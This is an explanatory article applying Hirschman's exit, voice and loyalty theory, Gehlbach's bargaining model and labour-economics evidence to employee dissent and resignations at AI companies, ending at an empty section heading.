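# Exit, voice and loyalty among employees of AI companies

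## Hirschman's theory of exit and voice

In his short 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the German-born American economist Albert Hirschman set out a theory of what people do when an organisation they belong to, work for or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organisation's conduct, which he called voice. Scholars have since applied both ideas to trade unions, school vouchers, migration, political parties and divorce.

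The theory also fits a series of disputes at companies that build advanced AI. Since 2018, employees of Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have petitioned against military work, resigned publicly, and left to found or join rivals. In one case, nearly all of a company's employees threatened to leave together. Some employees got what they asked for and others got nothing. Hirschman wrote far more about customers, citizens and party members than about employees, so most applications of his theory to these companies are inferences.

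### How managers find out that something is wrong

Hirschman assumed that every organisation sometimes performs worse than it could. A railway runs late, or a manufacturer sells faulty goods, often because of slackness that managers could correct if they noticed it and had a reason to act. Economists had paid little attention to this kind of recovery because, in a competitive market, customers move to a better firm and it hardly matters to the public whether the worse one improves. Hirschman thought it wasteful to let the worse firm decline, and a school system or a state may have no better alternative to replace it. He therefore asked how the people in charge learn of a decline while they can still correct it.

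One route is exit, in which the customer stops buying, the member resigns or the employee quits. Managers notice the fall in sales or numbers, look for its cause and try a remedy. Hirschman argued that a firm can recover this way only if some customers are alert and others inert. The alert customers warn the managers by leaving, while the inert ones keep buying, so the firm doesn't go under before its managers can fix the problem.

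The other route is voice, such as a complaint to a manager, an appeal over the manager's head, a petition, or a public protest. Voice takes more effort than exit but conveys more information. In an article that revisits his book and shares its title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". A manager who sees sales fall knows that something is wrong but has to guess what. Sales may not even fall if several equally poor suppliers keep swapping dissatisfied customers, because each gains about as many as it loses. The same could happen among employers that keep hiring one another's discontented staff.

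Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that makes a member slower to leave an organisation they disagree with.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later study of Hirschman's original text, recounts that he criticized both economists and political scientists. Economists thought about markets and therefore about exit, while political scientists thought about politics and therefore about voice. The interesting part of his theory is what happens when people have both options at once.

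### The Nigerian railway

Hirschman began developing his theory after observing Nigeria's state railway in the 1960s. Trucks competed with the trains for long-distance freight, including groundnuts, which travelled some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. A railway should have a large advantage over that distance, but this one was losing traffic to trucks, and years of competition had not improved its bad service. Standard economics would predict that losing customers forces a poor supplier to improve.

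Hirschman's explanation was that the shippers who suffered most from late and unreliable trains moved to trucks, and they were also the people who would have complained loudest if they had stayed. Their leaving also did the railway's managers little harm, because the government covered the losses. If the railway had been the only way to move groundnuts, those shippers would have had to fight for better trains.

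In Hirschman's account, the people who exit are those who care most about quality and have somewhere better to go. When public schools decline, he argued, the parents most concerned about education are the first to pay for private ones, so the public schools lose the parents most likely to have pressed for reform.

Hirschman found some evidence for the same conclusion in a study by J.S. MacDonald of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. Provinces with heavy emigration had a lower socialist vote and less militant labour than provinces with little emigration. MacDonald attributed the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, which could have caused both the militancy and the low emigration. Hirschman still took the figures as a sign that emigration had reduced the conflict the Italian state faced.

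Leaders can recognize that exit removes critics, and allow it for that reason. Hirschman thought this explained why Fidel Castro let so many Cubans emigrate. In his account, Castro wanted little dissent but did not want an all-powerful secret police, so he let the dissenters leave and accepted the loss of skilled people. Company managers may make a milder version of the same calculation when a persistent critic leaves, because they lose that person's work but no longer have to argue with them.

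### Two propositions that pull against each other

On pages 82 to 85 of the 1970 book, Hirschman explained why it would be a mistake for anyone who wants staff to speak up to make it hard for them to quit. The chance to leave makes people less willing to use voice, as the railway shows, but it also makes the voice they do use more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to a critic whose departure would hurt them. The critic doesn't have to make the threat aloud, as long as everyone involved understands that leaving is possible.

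Hirschman concluded that exit should be possible but not too easy or attractive. Managers can ignore complaints from people who cannot leave, while people who can leave painlessly do so before they complain. Voice works best among members who could leave but would rather stay. Hirschman did not say how easy exit should be for a given organisation, and his theory does not quantify it. Bargaining models go some way towards measuring it by comparing what each side would have left if the relationship ended.

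The threat of exit also has to be credible when the company makes the decision. Employees add little weight to an objection now if they could not find other work until next year, or if they were ready to quit last month but have since settled down. A company may face much weaker opposition from the same people if it delays a contested decision until employees are less angry, or announces it only after signing the contract.

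Both propositions have exceptions, some of which Hirschman pointed out himself. The chance to leave can make people more willing to speak up. He later suggested that parents who had kept quiet because they were afraid or felt powerless might start to complain once they had vouchers that would pay for a different school. Similarly, an employee with another job offer has much less to fear from being fired.

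Voice can also succeed without the threat of exit. The most conservative Republicans and the most left-wing Democrats have nowhere else to go, so if voice depended on that threat, their parties could safely ignore them. Hirschman cited the nominations of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972 as proof that such members can prevail. People who cannot leave sometimes put all their energy into winning the argument. But these members could also vote on the nominee, and employees seldom have comparable power in a company. An employee who has no vote and cannot credibly threaten to leave must rely on persuasion or on embarrassing the company in public.

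Political theorists still disagree about how much of the power of voice comes from exit. *Taking Voice Seriously* contrasts Hirschman's original text with a game-theoretic model by William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017) and with Mark Warren's case (2011) for using exit to give citizens power.

### Boycotts and strikes

Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice. Boycotters stop buying, so the firm loses money as it would from any other exit, but they also say why they stopped and what would bring them back. Unlike customers who only threaten to leave, boycotters have already left and promise to return if the firm makes the change they want. That promise matters because a firm that expects its customers to stay away whatever it does has no reason to give in to them.

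Boycotters are often customers who have no other supplier but can do without the product for a while. When they stop buying, both they and the company lose something. Hirschman compared this with a strike, and the two are closely alike. Strikers lose wages while the employer loses output, and they intend to return on better terms. But strikers usually can't hold out as long, because six months without a salary is harder to bear than six months without a brand of coffee.

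A collective threat to resign differs from a strike because strikers intend to keep their jobs. Staff who threaten to resign as a group may have another employer ready to hire them. In that case they lose little by leaving, while the company may lose them for good. This makes the threat stronger, as long as the company believes that the other offer is real and that the staff would leave.

### When the member is an employee

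Labour economists took up the theory within a decade. In *The Two Faces of Unionism*, Freeman and Medoff (1979) extended the ideas of exit and voice from customers to workers, treating quitting as exit. They saw trade unions largely as a channel for voice, through which managers learn about discontent they would otherwise have to infer from resignations.

If voice can substitute for exit, workers with a union should quit less, and they do. But this could be because unions attract people who tend to stay in jobs anyway. Freeman (1978), in *A Fixed Effect Logit Model of the Impact of Unionism on Quits*, tried to rule this out with a statistical method that removes whatever is constant about each worker, including a disposition to stay or go. Freeman attributed most of the difference to unionism itself, which gives dissatisfied workers alternatives to quitting, such as grievance arbitration.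 This is decent evidence that a working channel for complaints keeps people from leaving, but it does not show that the complaints changed what companies did.

David Lewin objects to the whole approach on related grounds. He argues that voice may be a useful idea for studying conflict at work, but that power is a necessary one, and that Freeman and Medoff play it down. The criticism applies with some force to AI companies, because a firm can run staff surveys, open forums and question sessions with the chief executive, all of which count as voice, and still do what it had already planned.

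The theory also changes when applied to employees instead of customers because employees make the product. When an engineer leaves, the firm loses part of its ability to produce, rather than one customer's money. How much it loses depends on who the engineer is and how quickly someone else could do the work. Ten departures from one small research team could do more damage than several hundred spread across a large company.

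Employees also depend on their wages. Hirschman's book assumed that people could generally leave without losing anything, except where loyalty held them back, and Hirschman later conceded that this was too simple. A customer can change brands easily, but someone who quits a job may give up income, company shares or the right to live in the country. Voice is risky as well, because an employer can dismiss a critic, while a shop rarely turns away a customer for complaining. When a campaign succeeds, everyone who wanted the change benefits, including colleagues who stayed silent, so each person has a reason to let others take the risk.

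*Should We Clash or Should I Go?* (Godechot and Salibekyan, 2015) applies to work a distinction Hirschman drew for consumers, who tend to leave when they are unhappy with a price and complain when they are unhappy with quality. In the paper, low pay corresponds to a high price and bad working conditions to poor quality. Many disputes at AI companies fit neither category. An employee who opposes a weapons contract may be content with the salary, the colleagues and even the product, but object to what the company does with it. Quitting ends that employee's part in the work but leaves the contract in place, whereas a groundnut shipper who moved to trucks at least solved the shipper's own problem.

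Hirschman's book counted speaking out purely as a cost. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, persuaded him that people sometimes find it rewarding in itself. He thought this most likely when the public interest is at stake, and so expected more voice over such issues than the book had allowed for. Customers go elsewhere if a food product loses its flavour, for example, but they protest if it becomes a health hazard. Shareholders behaved similarly. Under the old Wall Street rule, investors who disliked a company's management were supposed to sell, but when the complaint was pollution or racial discrimination, American universities generally kept their shares and used them to press for change. Employees worried about the safety of AI have a similar motive, but unlike a university that votes against management, they may risk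 their livelihoods.

To apply all this to a particular dispute takes four pieces of information.

1. What did the staff ask for? Anyone can check later whether a company cancelled a named contract. A general appeal for more caution is much harder to score, and some people resign without asking for anything.
2. How easily could they leave? This depends on job offers, savings, unvested shares, visas and any legal terms attached to departure, all as they stood when the company made its decision.
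3. What would their leaving have cost the company? Numbers matter less here than how hard the people were to replace and whether a competitor stood to gain them.
4. What changed, and what else could have caused it? Customers, investors, regulators and journalists often press a company at the same time as its staff. Employees had leverage only if management made a decision that it would not otherwise have made, and a concession that comes a week after a petition does not settle that. Silence is no easier to interpret. The staff may agree with the company or be afraid of it, or the people who would have objected may, like the groundnut shippers, already have gone.

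## When a threat to leave gives employees bargaining power

Hirschman's advice that exit should be possible but not too easy leaves open how easy is too easy. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), the political scientist Scott Gehlbach made the question precise by treating a dispute as a bargain between an organisation's leaders and the members who can leave it. He wrote mostly about citizens and states, but meant the model to cover any organisation whose members can leave, including companies.

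### Gehlbach's model

Staff and leaders disagree about a single policy, x, which can take any value from 0 to 1. At 0 the leaders get exactly what they want, and at 1 the staff do. The staff's payoff is x and the leaders' is 1 − x, so their payoffs add up to 1 as long as they stay together. For a company deciding how much military work to do, 0 might mean taking every contract on offer and 1 might mean taking none.

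If the staff leave, they get their outside option, qC, and the leaders get the company's fallback, qL (C stands for citizens and L for leadership). Gehlbach assumed that qC + qL is less than 1, the total value if the staff stay, so a break-up always wastes something. The amount wasted, 1 − qC − qL, is the surplus the two sides gain by staying together, and they bargain over how to divide it.

The staff move first by deciding whether to organise, where w is the effort and risk of doing so. If they organise, they negotiate with the leaders over x. If they don't, the leaders announce a policy. In both cases the staff can still leave at the end. Solving a game like this means starting from the last step and working backwards.

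Unorganised staff will stay for any policy that is at least as good as leaving. The leaders want x as low as possible, so they offer x = qC and keep the whole surplus. The staff get this much without saying anything, because the leaders have to match what the staff could get elsewhere.

Organised staff do better. Gehlbach assumed that they and the leaders split the surplus equally, which is the standard result economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Each side gets what it would have had after a break-up plus half of the surplus. For the staff that comes to

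x = qC + (1 − qC − qL)/2 = (1 + qC − qL)/2.

The leaders get the rest, (1 − qC + qL)/2, which is qL plus half the surplus. An unequal split would change the figures but not the pattern, as long as the staff get some of the surplus.

It is now possible to say when organising is worth the trouble. The staff compare what they would get from bargaining, less the cost, with what they would get by keeping quiet:

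(1 + qC − qL)/2 − w > qC.

Taking qC from both sides and rearranging gives

w < (1 − qC − qL)/2.

In words, staff organise when it costs them less than half the surplus.

Hirschman's two propositions about exit follow from these formulas. Suppose a rival starts hiring and qC rises by 0.1. Unorganised staff gain the full 0.1. Organised staff gain only 0.05, because the surplus shrinks by 0.1, which takes 0.05 from their half. A better outside option therefore improves the result of an existing campaign, but it improves the result of staying silent by more, which weakens the case for starting a campaign.

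A weaker fallback for the company, by contrast, makes staff harder to replace but helps only those in a position to bargain. If qL falls by 0.1, organised staff gain 0.05 and unorganised staff gain nothing, since the leaders were already giving them the least they would accept. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with long delays in their wages. The worst delays were often at employers that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from people quitting, so the workers could expect to win little by organising.

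### Three cases

Some invented numbers show how much the answer can vary. Keep the cost of organising, w, at 0.2 throughout.

| Outside option (qC) | Company's fallback (qL) | Half the surplus | Do staff organise? | Policy (x) | Staff, after costs | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

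In the first row, the staff have poor alternatives and the company could manage fairly well without them. A campaign would raise x to 0.35, but after the cost of 0.2 they would be left with 0.15, less than they get by saying nothing. In the second row, the company would suffer badly if they left, so they organise and win 0.55, which leaves them with 0.35 after the cost.

The staff in the third row have a good alternative to staying. The leaders know this and offer them 0.6, the best result of the three groups, before anyone complains. Organising would raise the policy to 0.75 but leave the staff with 0.55 once the burden of organising is subtracted, slightly less than they get by staying quiet.

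Someone who counted petitions would conclude that the second group had all the influence and could not tell the first group from the third, because employees can have influence without much open voice. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which a government that depends on citizens who can leave avoids provoking them. They warned that researchers will rarely observe the most powerful people using their power.

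Employee influence at AI companies is hard to measure when managers anticipate objections. If they never pursue a contract because they expect staff to object, there is no petition, no resignation and probably no news story. Public disputes therefore over-represent cases in which managers misjudged their staff or did not need to care how they would react.

### Why leaders might leave the door open

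So far w and qC have been fixed, but companies can change both. Gehlbach lets leaders change them, at a cost, before staff decide whether to organise. He also adds a random element to the cost of organising, so leaders know only how likely a campaign is.

Leaders always gain from a higher w if they can raise it easily enough, because its only effect is to make a campaign less likely, and they are better off without one. A company might raise w by closing internal forums or by dismissing the first people to circulate a letter.

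Restricting exit is riskier. A lower qC lets leaders offer less, whether or not the staff have organised, but it also makes the staff more likely to organise. In the third row of the table, the leaders get 0.4. Suppose they introduce terms that make leaving expensive, and qC drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Half the surplus is now 0.25, more than the cost of organising, so the staff organise and the policy moves to 0.65. The leaders end up with 0.35, and the staff are also worse off, with 0.45 after the cost of organising.

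A smaller restriction would have worked, because with qC at 0.5 the staff have nothing to gain by organising and the leaders get 0.5. A much harsher restriction would also have worked, because with qC at 0.2 the staff organise but bargain from such a weak position that the leaders get 0.45. A company therefore can't assume that every obstacle to leaving makes its staff easier to manage.

Loyalty can change either number, by making departure more painful (an exit tax) or by making a push for change easier (a voice subsidy).

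### Skills that are worth more in one place

To assess an employee's outside option, labour economists usually start from the economist Gary Becker's distinction between two kinds of human capital. General human capital is skill worth as much to other employers as to the present one, while firm-specific human capital is worth more at the present employer than anywhere else. Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, summarize Becker's conclusions about who pays for training. Workers pay for general training themselves, often through lower wages while they learn, because they can take the benefit to any employer. Specific training doesn't raise their wage elsewhere, so the employer may pay for all of it.

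Knowing how to train a large neural network is mostly a general skill, useful at other companies, while knowing why a particular company's last three training runs failed and which parts of its code people are afraid to change is mostly specific to that company.

Skills specific to one company lower both outside payoffs, qC and qL. Gehlbach set the value of staying together at 1, so these payoffs are fractions of that value. An engineer who has spent years learning one company's systems produces more there than anywhere else, so the engineer's outside option is small by comparison. The company's fallback is also small, because it can't hire a ready-made replacement.

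Suppose qC is 0.5 and qL is 0.3, and a few years of specific experience lowers each by 0.3. Organised staff get 0.6 both before and after, because the bargained policy depends only on the difference between qC and qL. Unorganised staff drop from 0.5 to 0.2, so organising would now gain them 0.4 rather than 0.1, before subtracting whatever it takes to organise. Long service in a specialised job thus weakens staff who accept whatever the company offers, and gives them much more reason to bargain.

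Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. Once one side has invested in something worth little outside the relationship, the other can demand better terms. An employee who has mastered an in-house system may never get the promised pay rise. A company that has spent a year training someone, or has bought expensive equipment that only its current staff know how to run, may face new demands from those employees. If either side expects this, it invests less to begin with.

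Contracts don't solve the problem, because employees can generally quit at will and companies can usually dismiss them. Stole and Zwiebel built their model of the firm on that fact. In their model, an employee who has received specific training can bargain for part of the gain, so the employee and the company end up sharing the cost equally. This differs from Becker's answer.

AI researchers do not fit neatly into either of Becker's categories. Several companies want their skills, so they have a good outside option. Few people have those skills, and even a well-qualified replacement needs time to learn what the departing researcher knew about the current project, so the company's fallback is poor. The third row of the table shows this combination. If the model is roughly right, managers should often give way to these researchers before a campaign starts. Software that could do their work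 would raise qL and weaken their bargaining position.

One reason this conclusion may not hold is that companies can offer money instead of changing their policy. Leaders in Gehlbach's model can offer only the policy, whereas a company can give a researcher a large raise and keep the contract the researcher objected to. A credible threat to leave then benefits the employee a lot but does nothing for the cause. Some objectors will refuse the money, and the company has to guess which ones.

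The outside option also has to be better in the respect the employee cares about. Someone who objects to military work gains little by moving to a rival that does the same work for the same customer, even at twice the salary. Job offers therefore overstate how easily people can leave over a matter of principle.

### Teams that are worth more together

In Gehlbach's model, employees stay or leave as a group. Stole and Zwiebel studied employees who negotiate one at a time, and had in mind people important enough to do so, such as division heads and key engineers. They assumed that a company cannot replace anyone who leaves until after the current round of production, for instance because training takes too long.

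When an employee leaves such a company, it loses that person's output and some of its bargaining power with everyone who remains, since each of them is now harder to do without and can renegotiate their own pay. A manager deciding whether to meet an employee's demand has to consider both losses.

In the simplest example, a company produces 6 with one employee and 7 with two, and anyone can earn 2 elsewhere. With one employee, the two sides evenly split the 4 that remains after subtracting the outside wage, so the employee earns 4 and the company keeps 2. If the company hires a second person, each employee earns about 2.33 and the company keeps about 2.33. The second employee adds only 1 to output and costs more than twice that, but the company still profits from the hire because it lowers the first employee's pay from 4 to about 2.33.

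Stole and Zwiebel concluded that firms in this position will employ more people than efficiency requires. Having several people who understand each critical system is ordinary good practice for an AI company, in case one of them falls ill. It also makes any one person's threat to leave much weaker.

Whether employees get more by bargaining separately or as a union depends on how much they need one another. Suppose two people together produce 6 and could earn nothing elsewhere. If their skills overlap, so that the first adds 4 and the second only 2, they get about 2.67 in total by bargaining separately and 3 as a union. If neither can do much alone, so that the first adds 2 and the second adds 4, they get about 3.33 separately and still 3 as a union.

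So employees who depend on one another can do better by negotiating separately. Each can credibly threaten to leave and cut output by two thirds, and both can use that threat in their own negotiations, while a union can threaten to withdraw all of the output only once. Staff whose skills overlap are the ones who need to organise, because otherwise the company can play them off against each other.

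Pay is a special case, though, since a company can pay two people differently but can't cancel a weapons contract for one engineer and keep it for another. A close-knit research team that wants to change a policy has a different reason to act together, because its members can also leave together. A rival that hires five people who already work well as a group gets something it could not get by hiring any one of them, so the group's outside option may be better than the sum of the individual ones. Stole and Zwiebel held the outside wage fixed and did not model this, but it follows from the idea that some teams are worth more than their members are separately.

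Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found a mistake in a proof that Stole and Zwiebel published in 1996, and the result it was meant to establish does not hold. In the sequence of negotiations that Stole and Zwiebel described, employees who bargain first get more than those who bargain later, because part of every extra dollar paid to them comes out of their colleagues' wages rather than profit. A slightly different procedure, in which an employee who rejects the company's counter-offer goes to the back of the queue, does produce the equal wages in the examples above.

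### How hard employees are to replace

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses workers' deaths to study what a departure costs a company. Simply comparing firms that lose staff with firms that don't would be misleading, because people leave failing firms and bad managers. The study uses German social security records to identify about 34,000 workers who died before the age of 65 while employed at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. It excludes anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave during the previous five years, and matches each firm with a similar one where nobody died that year.

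When an employee died, the remaining colleagues earned about 0.6% more in the following year, or €187 on an average of €28,000, and became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years the firm's remaining staff together gained about €4,241, roughly 13% of what the dead colleague had earned in a year. If companies could replace people easily, a death would have no effect on colleagues' pay. The firms hired on average only 0.4 extra people in the first year after a death, so most did not find a replacement quickly.

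Jäger and colleagues used a model of hiring to estimate from these figures that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. Estimates from surveys of employers are typically closer to one month's pay. The surveys mostly count recruitment and training, and leave out the knowledge lost with the worker and the raises needed to keep everyone else. The range is wide because it depends on modelling choices, including how much of the extra pay reflects longer hours, but even its low end is several times the survey figure.

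The changes in colleagues' pay fit the distinction between overlapping and complementary skills. Raises went mainly to people in the same broad occupation as the person who died, who could presumably cover some of the work. When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, pay tended to fall for people in other occupations, perhaps because they had depended on that person to do their own jobs well. The estimates for managers are imprecise because fewer managers died.

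The estimated effects were larger where few other people nearby do the same job, as one might expect if employees there are harder to replace, but the differences were not statistically significant. A clearer result would have been useful because the labour market for leading AI researchers is extremely thin.

The small German firms in the study are very different from AI companies. The average worker who died was 46 and had trained through an apprenticeship, and all the deaths happened by 2008. The study still establishes that even fairly ordinary employees can be expensive to lose. It doesn't show whether they could have used this as bargaining power, because none of them bargained with their firms before they died.

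### Whether outside options change what people get

Other studies test whether a threat to leave gets employees a raise. This is hard to tell because whatever makes an engineer attractive to other companies usually also makes them more productive at their current one, so a raise may have nothing to do with the threat.

People often learn of job openings from former colleagues, so two employees in the same occupation at the same firm can hear about different openings because they have different former colleagues. Caldwell and Harmon (2019) relied on this difference in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*. Using monthly Danish records from 2008 to 2016, they measured what happened to employees when their former colleagues' current employers began hiring.

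Ten new positions at those firms made an employee 15% more likely to change jobs that month, from a base of about 1%. They also raised the average employee's earnings by about $50 over the year. That average is tiny because it includes everybody, and hardly anyone renegotiated. If all the gains went to those who did, a full-time worker among them would have got a raise of about 11%. People who stayed with their employer gained about a fifth as much as those who moved. It took a bigger change in outside opportunities to make someone leave than to get them a raise, as a bargaining model would predict.

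The effect on professionals was twice that on technicians and nearly five times that on the least skilled group. A study of people with two jobs, *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, found a similar divide. When the second job began to pay better, people in the top quarter of earners got a raise in their main job and were no more likely to quit it. People in the bottom quarter quit more often and got no significant raise, apparently because their employers set a wage and did not negotiate.

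Evidence from Austria is much less encouraging. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits, which changed how well employees would live if they left their jobs without another one. For each extra dollar of benefits, wages rose by less than one cent, and the data rule out an increase above three cents. The Nash bargaining model, which Gehlbach also used, predicts an increase of 24 to 48 cents.

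This doesn't contradict the Danish findings if the outside option that matters is another job. Few people would quit to live on benefits, and their employers know it. But it does mean qC should not include everything that improves life after leaving. Savings or generous severance might make someone braver about speaking up, but their manager may take no notice until a competitor makes them an offer.

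Senior AI researchers are highly paid specialists whom other firms try to recruit, so they belong to the group for whom outside options seem to matter most. Many of their colleagues in support, operations or policy jobs probably do not. All of this evidence concerns pay, not whether employees with better offers changed what their companies did, and a manager can grant a raise much more easily than give up a contract or a product launch. Freeman's finding that unionized workers quit less also doesn't show whether those workers changed what their companies did.

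### Whether people who cannot leave have any power

Clark, Golder and Golder took the strictest view of exit. In their model, a government has taken something from a citizen that is worth 1 to each of them. The citizen can leave and get E, put up with the loss and get 0, or protest, which costs c. The government values keeping the citizen at L. A protest succeeds only if the citizen would rather leave than put up with the loss (E is above 0) and the government values the citizen more than what it took (L is above 1). Otherwise the government ignores the protest, either because it knows the citizen will stay or because it would rather lose the citizen than give back what it took.

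A threat to leave gives employees bargaining power only if they can leave and the company values keeping them more than what it would have to give up. The second condition is easy to forget, but an employee with three job offers has no leverage over a company that would rather keep a contract than the employee. The first condition caused disagreement because it implies that people who cannot leave have no power, however loudly they complain.

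The political scientist Leonard Schoppa disputes this in *Taking Voice Seriously*. Schoppa argues that having no way out is one reason people organise, and that models that treat organising as a separate problem, already solved or not, leave out most of politics. When a government sharply raises the price of water, nobody can avoid paying, and a few early protesters can quickly become a crowd. People who stay in one place for years also get to know and trust each other, which helps them act together. The government may learn from the protest, for example, how badly the policy hurts or how well its opponents can organise, and it may change course long before anyone threatens to overthrow it.

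Schoppa therefore expects leaders to respond when leaving is very easy or almost impossible, and to respond least in between. In that middle range, people don't unite because they can still leave, but leaving is hard enough that few do. An engineer who will own valuable shares after two more years of working without complaint probably belongs to this group.

Schoppa also makes this criticism of Gehlbach, where it is less fair. In Gehlbach's model, a worse outside option makes staff more likely to organise, and organised staff with no outside option still get (1 − qL)/2, since the leaders would lose from a breakdown too. When the company cut qC from 0.6 to 0.4, it ended up with a policy closer to what its staff wanted, 0.65 instead of 0.6. This fits Schoppa's account, in which voice becomes effective when exit is difficult. The staff were still worse off overall, because they had to campaign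 for what they had previously been given without campaigning. The model does leave out Schoppa's suggestion that being stuck together makes organising easier.

Whether employees need a credible threat to leave depends largely on whether the company's leaders acted deliberately. Hirschman imagined a decline that managers would want to fix if they knew about it, so information alone can be enough. Clark, Golder and Golder imagined a government that knew exactly what it was doing. Signing a military contract is a deliberate decision, and learning that some staff are unhappy may not change the leaders' view. A safety problem that senior managers have overlooked is closer to Hirschman's case, and an employee with no job offers might well succeed by explaining it. Schoppa's argument is persuasive for disputes over deliberate decisions but weaker for overlooked problems. It is also untested, and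 Schoppa calls for experiments and observational studies of how people choose between leaving, speaking and staying silent.

### Staff who differ, and leaders who guess wrong

Gehlbach acknowledged that the model leaves a lot out. Its members are identical, so they have the same outside option and all stay or leave together. They organise whenever it would benefit them as a group, so the model omits the temptation to let colleagues take the risks. In a real company, an engineer with several offers works alongside someone whose visa depends on the job, and the leaders can treat them differently. They can give the first a retention bonus and ignore the second. They can also decide to lose a few people rather than change the policy, particularly if those people are the most likely to organise the others. East Germany's communist government similarly encouraged some of its most outspoken opponents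 to move to the West while keeping protest dangerous for everyone else.

The model also assumes that both sides know all the numbers. The leaders therefore always work out what it takes to keep the staff and offer at least that much, so nobody ever quits. Every resignation over principle is a sign that one of the model's assumptions has failed. Either the leaders misjudged how many people would leave, or they knew and were willing to lose them.

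Clark, Golder and Golder found that uncertainty tends to favour the side making demands. If leaders can't tell who would leave, they may give in to people who would have stayed, so employees without other job offers have good reason not to reveal that. Leaders don't benefit in the same way from being hard to predict. If a company would have backed down but gave no sign of it, it can lose people who would otherwise have stayed to argue.

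Departures also give information to the people who remain. In 1989 Hungary opened its border and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Under the basic model, easier exit should have discouraged protest, but the protests grew until the government fell. Gehlbach offered several explanations. The risk of a Soviet crackdown had receded, so organising was less dangerous, and a new leadership was more worried about losing people. The exodus may also have shown those who stayed how many of their neighbours were as unhappy as they were, and that the state could no longer stop them.

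Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German localities and found that higher emigration went with more protest where few people were leaving, but with less protest where many were. Similarly, a few resignations at a company could encourage the remaining employees to speak up, but if too many people resigned, hardly anyone would be left to organise.

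## How loyalty can strengthen or silence dissent

Hirschman argued in his 1970 book that loyalty normally delays exit and activates voice, keeping enough critics in an organisation to protest. Members who feel attached to an organisation put up with its decline for longer and, because they stay while unhappy, look for ways to reverse it. They also tend to believe that someone can reverse it. Hirschman saw this hope even in the slogan "our country, right or wrong", which would make little sense to someone who expected the country to be wrong for ever.

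Hirschman thought loyalty did the most good where it looked least rational, when members could easily switch to something almost identical. Without some attachment, the most demanding members would leave at the first disappointment, as the groundnut shippers did in Nigeria. The leading AI companies do similar work and recruit the same people, so a researcher who dislikes a decision at one can often move to another. If Hirschman was right, serious opposition inside these companies depends on people who stay longer than their outside job offers would justify.

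### From complaint to resignation

Hirschman plotted how much voice a member uses as their disagreement with an organisation grows. Suppose disagreement is measured from 0 to 10, and an engineer's disagreement rises slowly as their company takes on work they like less and less.

Up to point 4 on the diagram, the engineer complains a little more with each step. At 4, a colleague with the same opinions but no loyalty to the company would quit. The engineer stays, unhappily, and pushes harder for change, so the line becomes steeper. German communists who disagreed with the party line but stayed in the party used to say they had a bellyache. At 7 the engineer threatens to resign, and the line jumps because the company could now lose an employee if it ignores the same objections. At 9 the engineer resigns.

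The distance from 4 to 9 measures how strongly loyalty holds this engineer, but the engineer's leverage depends more on where in that range the threat to leave comes. Between 4 and 7 the engineer objects loudly but does not consider leaving, and managers who realise this can treat the complaints like those of someone who has nowhere else to go. A threat to leave backs up the objections only between 7 and 9. An engineer who first mentions resigning at 8.9 and quits a week later has been extremely loyal, but has given the company almost no time to respond.

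### When loyalty mutes both exit and voice

The diagram assumes that the member notices the decline. Hirschman pointed out that some people don't, because they would rather believe they chose well. This unconscious loyalty delays exit, as other loyalty does, but it produces no voice because the member feels no discontent to express.

Hirschman expected loyalty to delay dissent when joining an organisation had been difficult or expensive, because members would be slow to admit that the organisation was getting worse. He drew on a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which students who had gone through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked a dull discussion more than students who had got in easily. Once such members did admit the decline, Hirschman expected them to fight harder than anyone else, to prove that joining had been worthwhile.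 This second prediction was a conjecture, and his book includes a design for an experiment to test it.

Someone who gave up an academic career or moved to another country to join a company that promised to develop AI safely has made a large sacrifice of this sort. Hirschman's reasoning implies that this person will be slow to conclude that the company has broken its promise, but will then oppose it with unusual stubbornness. A manager who took the early silence as a sign of contentment would therefore badly underestimate the later opposition.

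High exit penalties work differently, because the member may be fully aware of the decline. A gang may kill a deserter, and a totalitarian party may take away a former member's livelihood. Such penalties deter people from leaving and from threatening to leave, since the threat alone can bring on the punishment. At 7, the engineer in the example above would say nothing about resigning, and would either leave later without warning or never leave.

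Families and nations are also very hard to leave, but Hirschman did not expect their members to stay silent in the same way. People are usually born into these groups and feel entitled to complain, and they may complain more because leaving is almost unthinkable. Gangs and totalitarian parties make it hard both to join and to leave, and they also suppress voice, so their leaders have no reliable way to learn of their own mistakes. He suggested that this could be why families and nations have lasted longer than gangs and totalitarian parties.

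Employees of AI companies face much milder penalties, such as the loss of unvested shares or of a work visa. These penalties are also distinct from loyalty, though the two are easy to confuse because both keep staff turnover low. Once the shares have vested, a researcher who stayed for them may behave very differently from one who stayed out of devotion to the company.

Hirschman argued that leaders may promote loyalty in the hope of reducing both complaints and departures. Leaders benefit in the long run from learning what is wrong, but in the short run they want freedom to act, and complaints and departures both limit that freedom.

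### Exit taxes and voice subsidies

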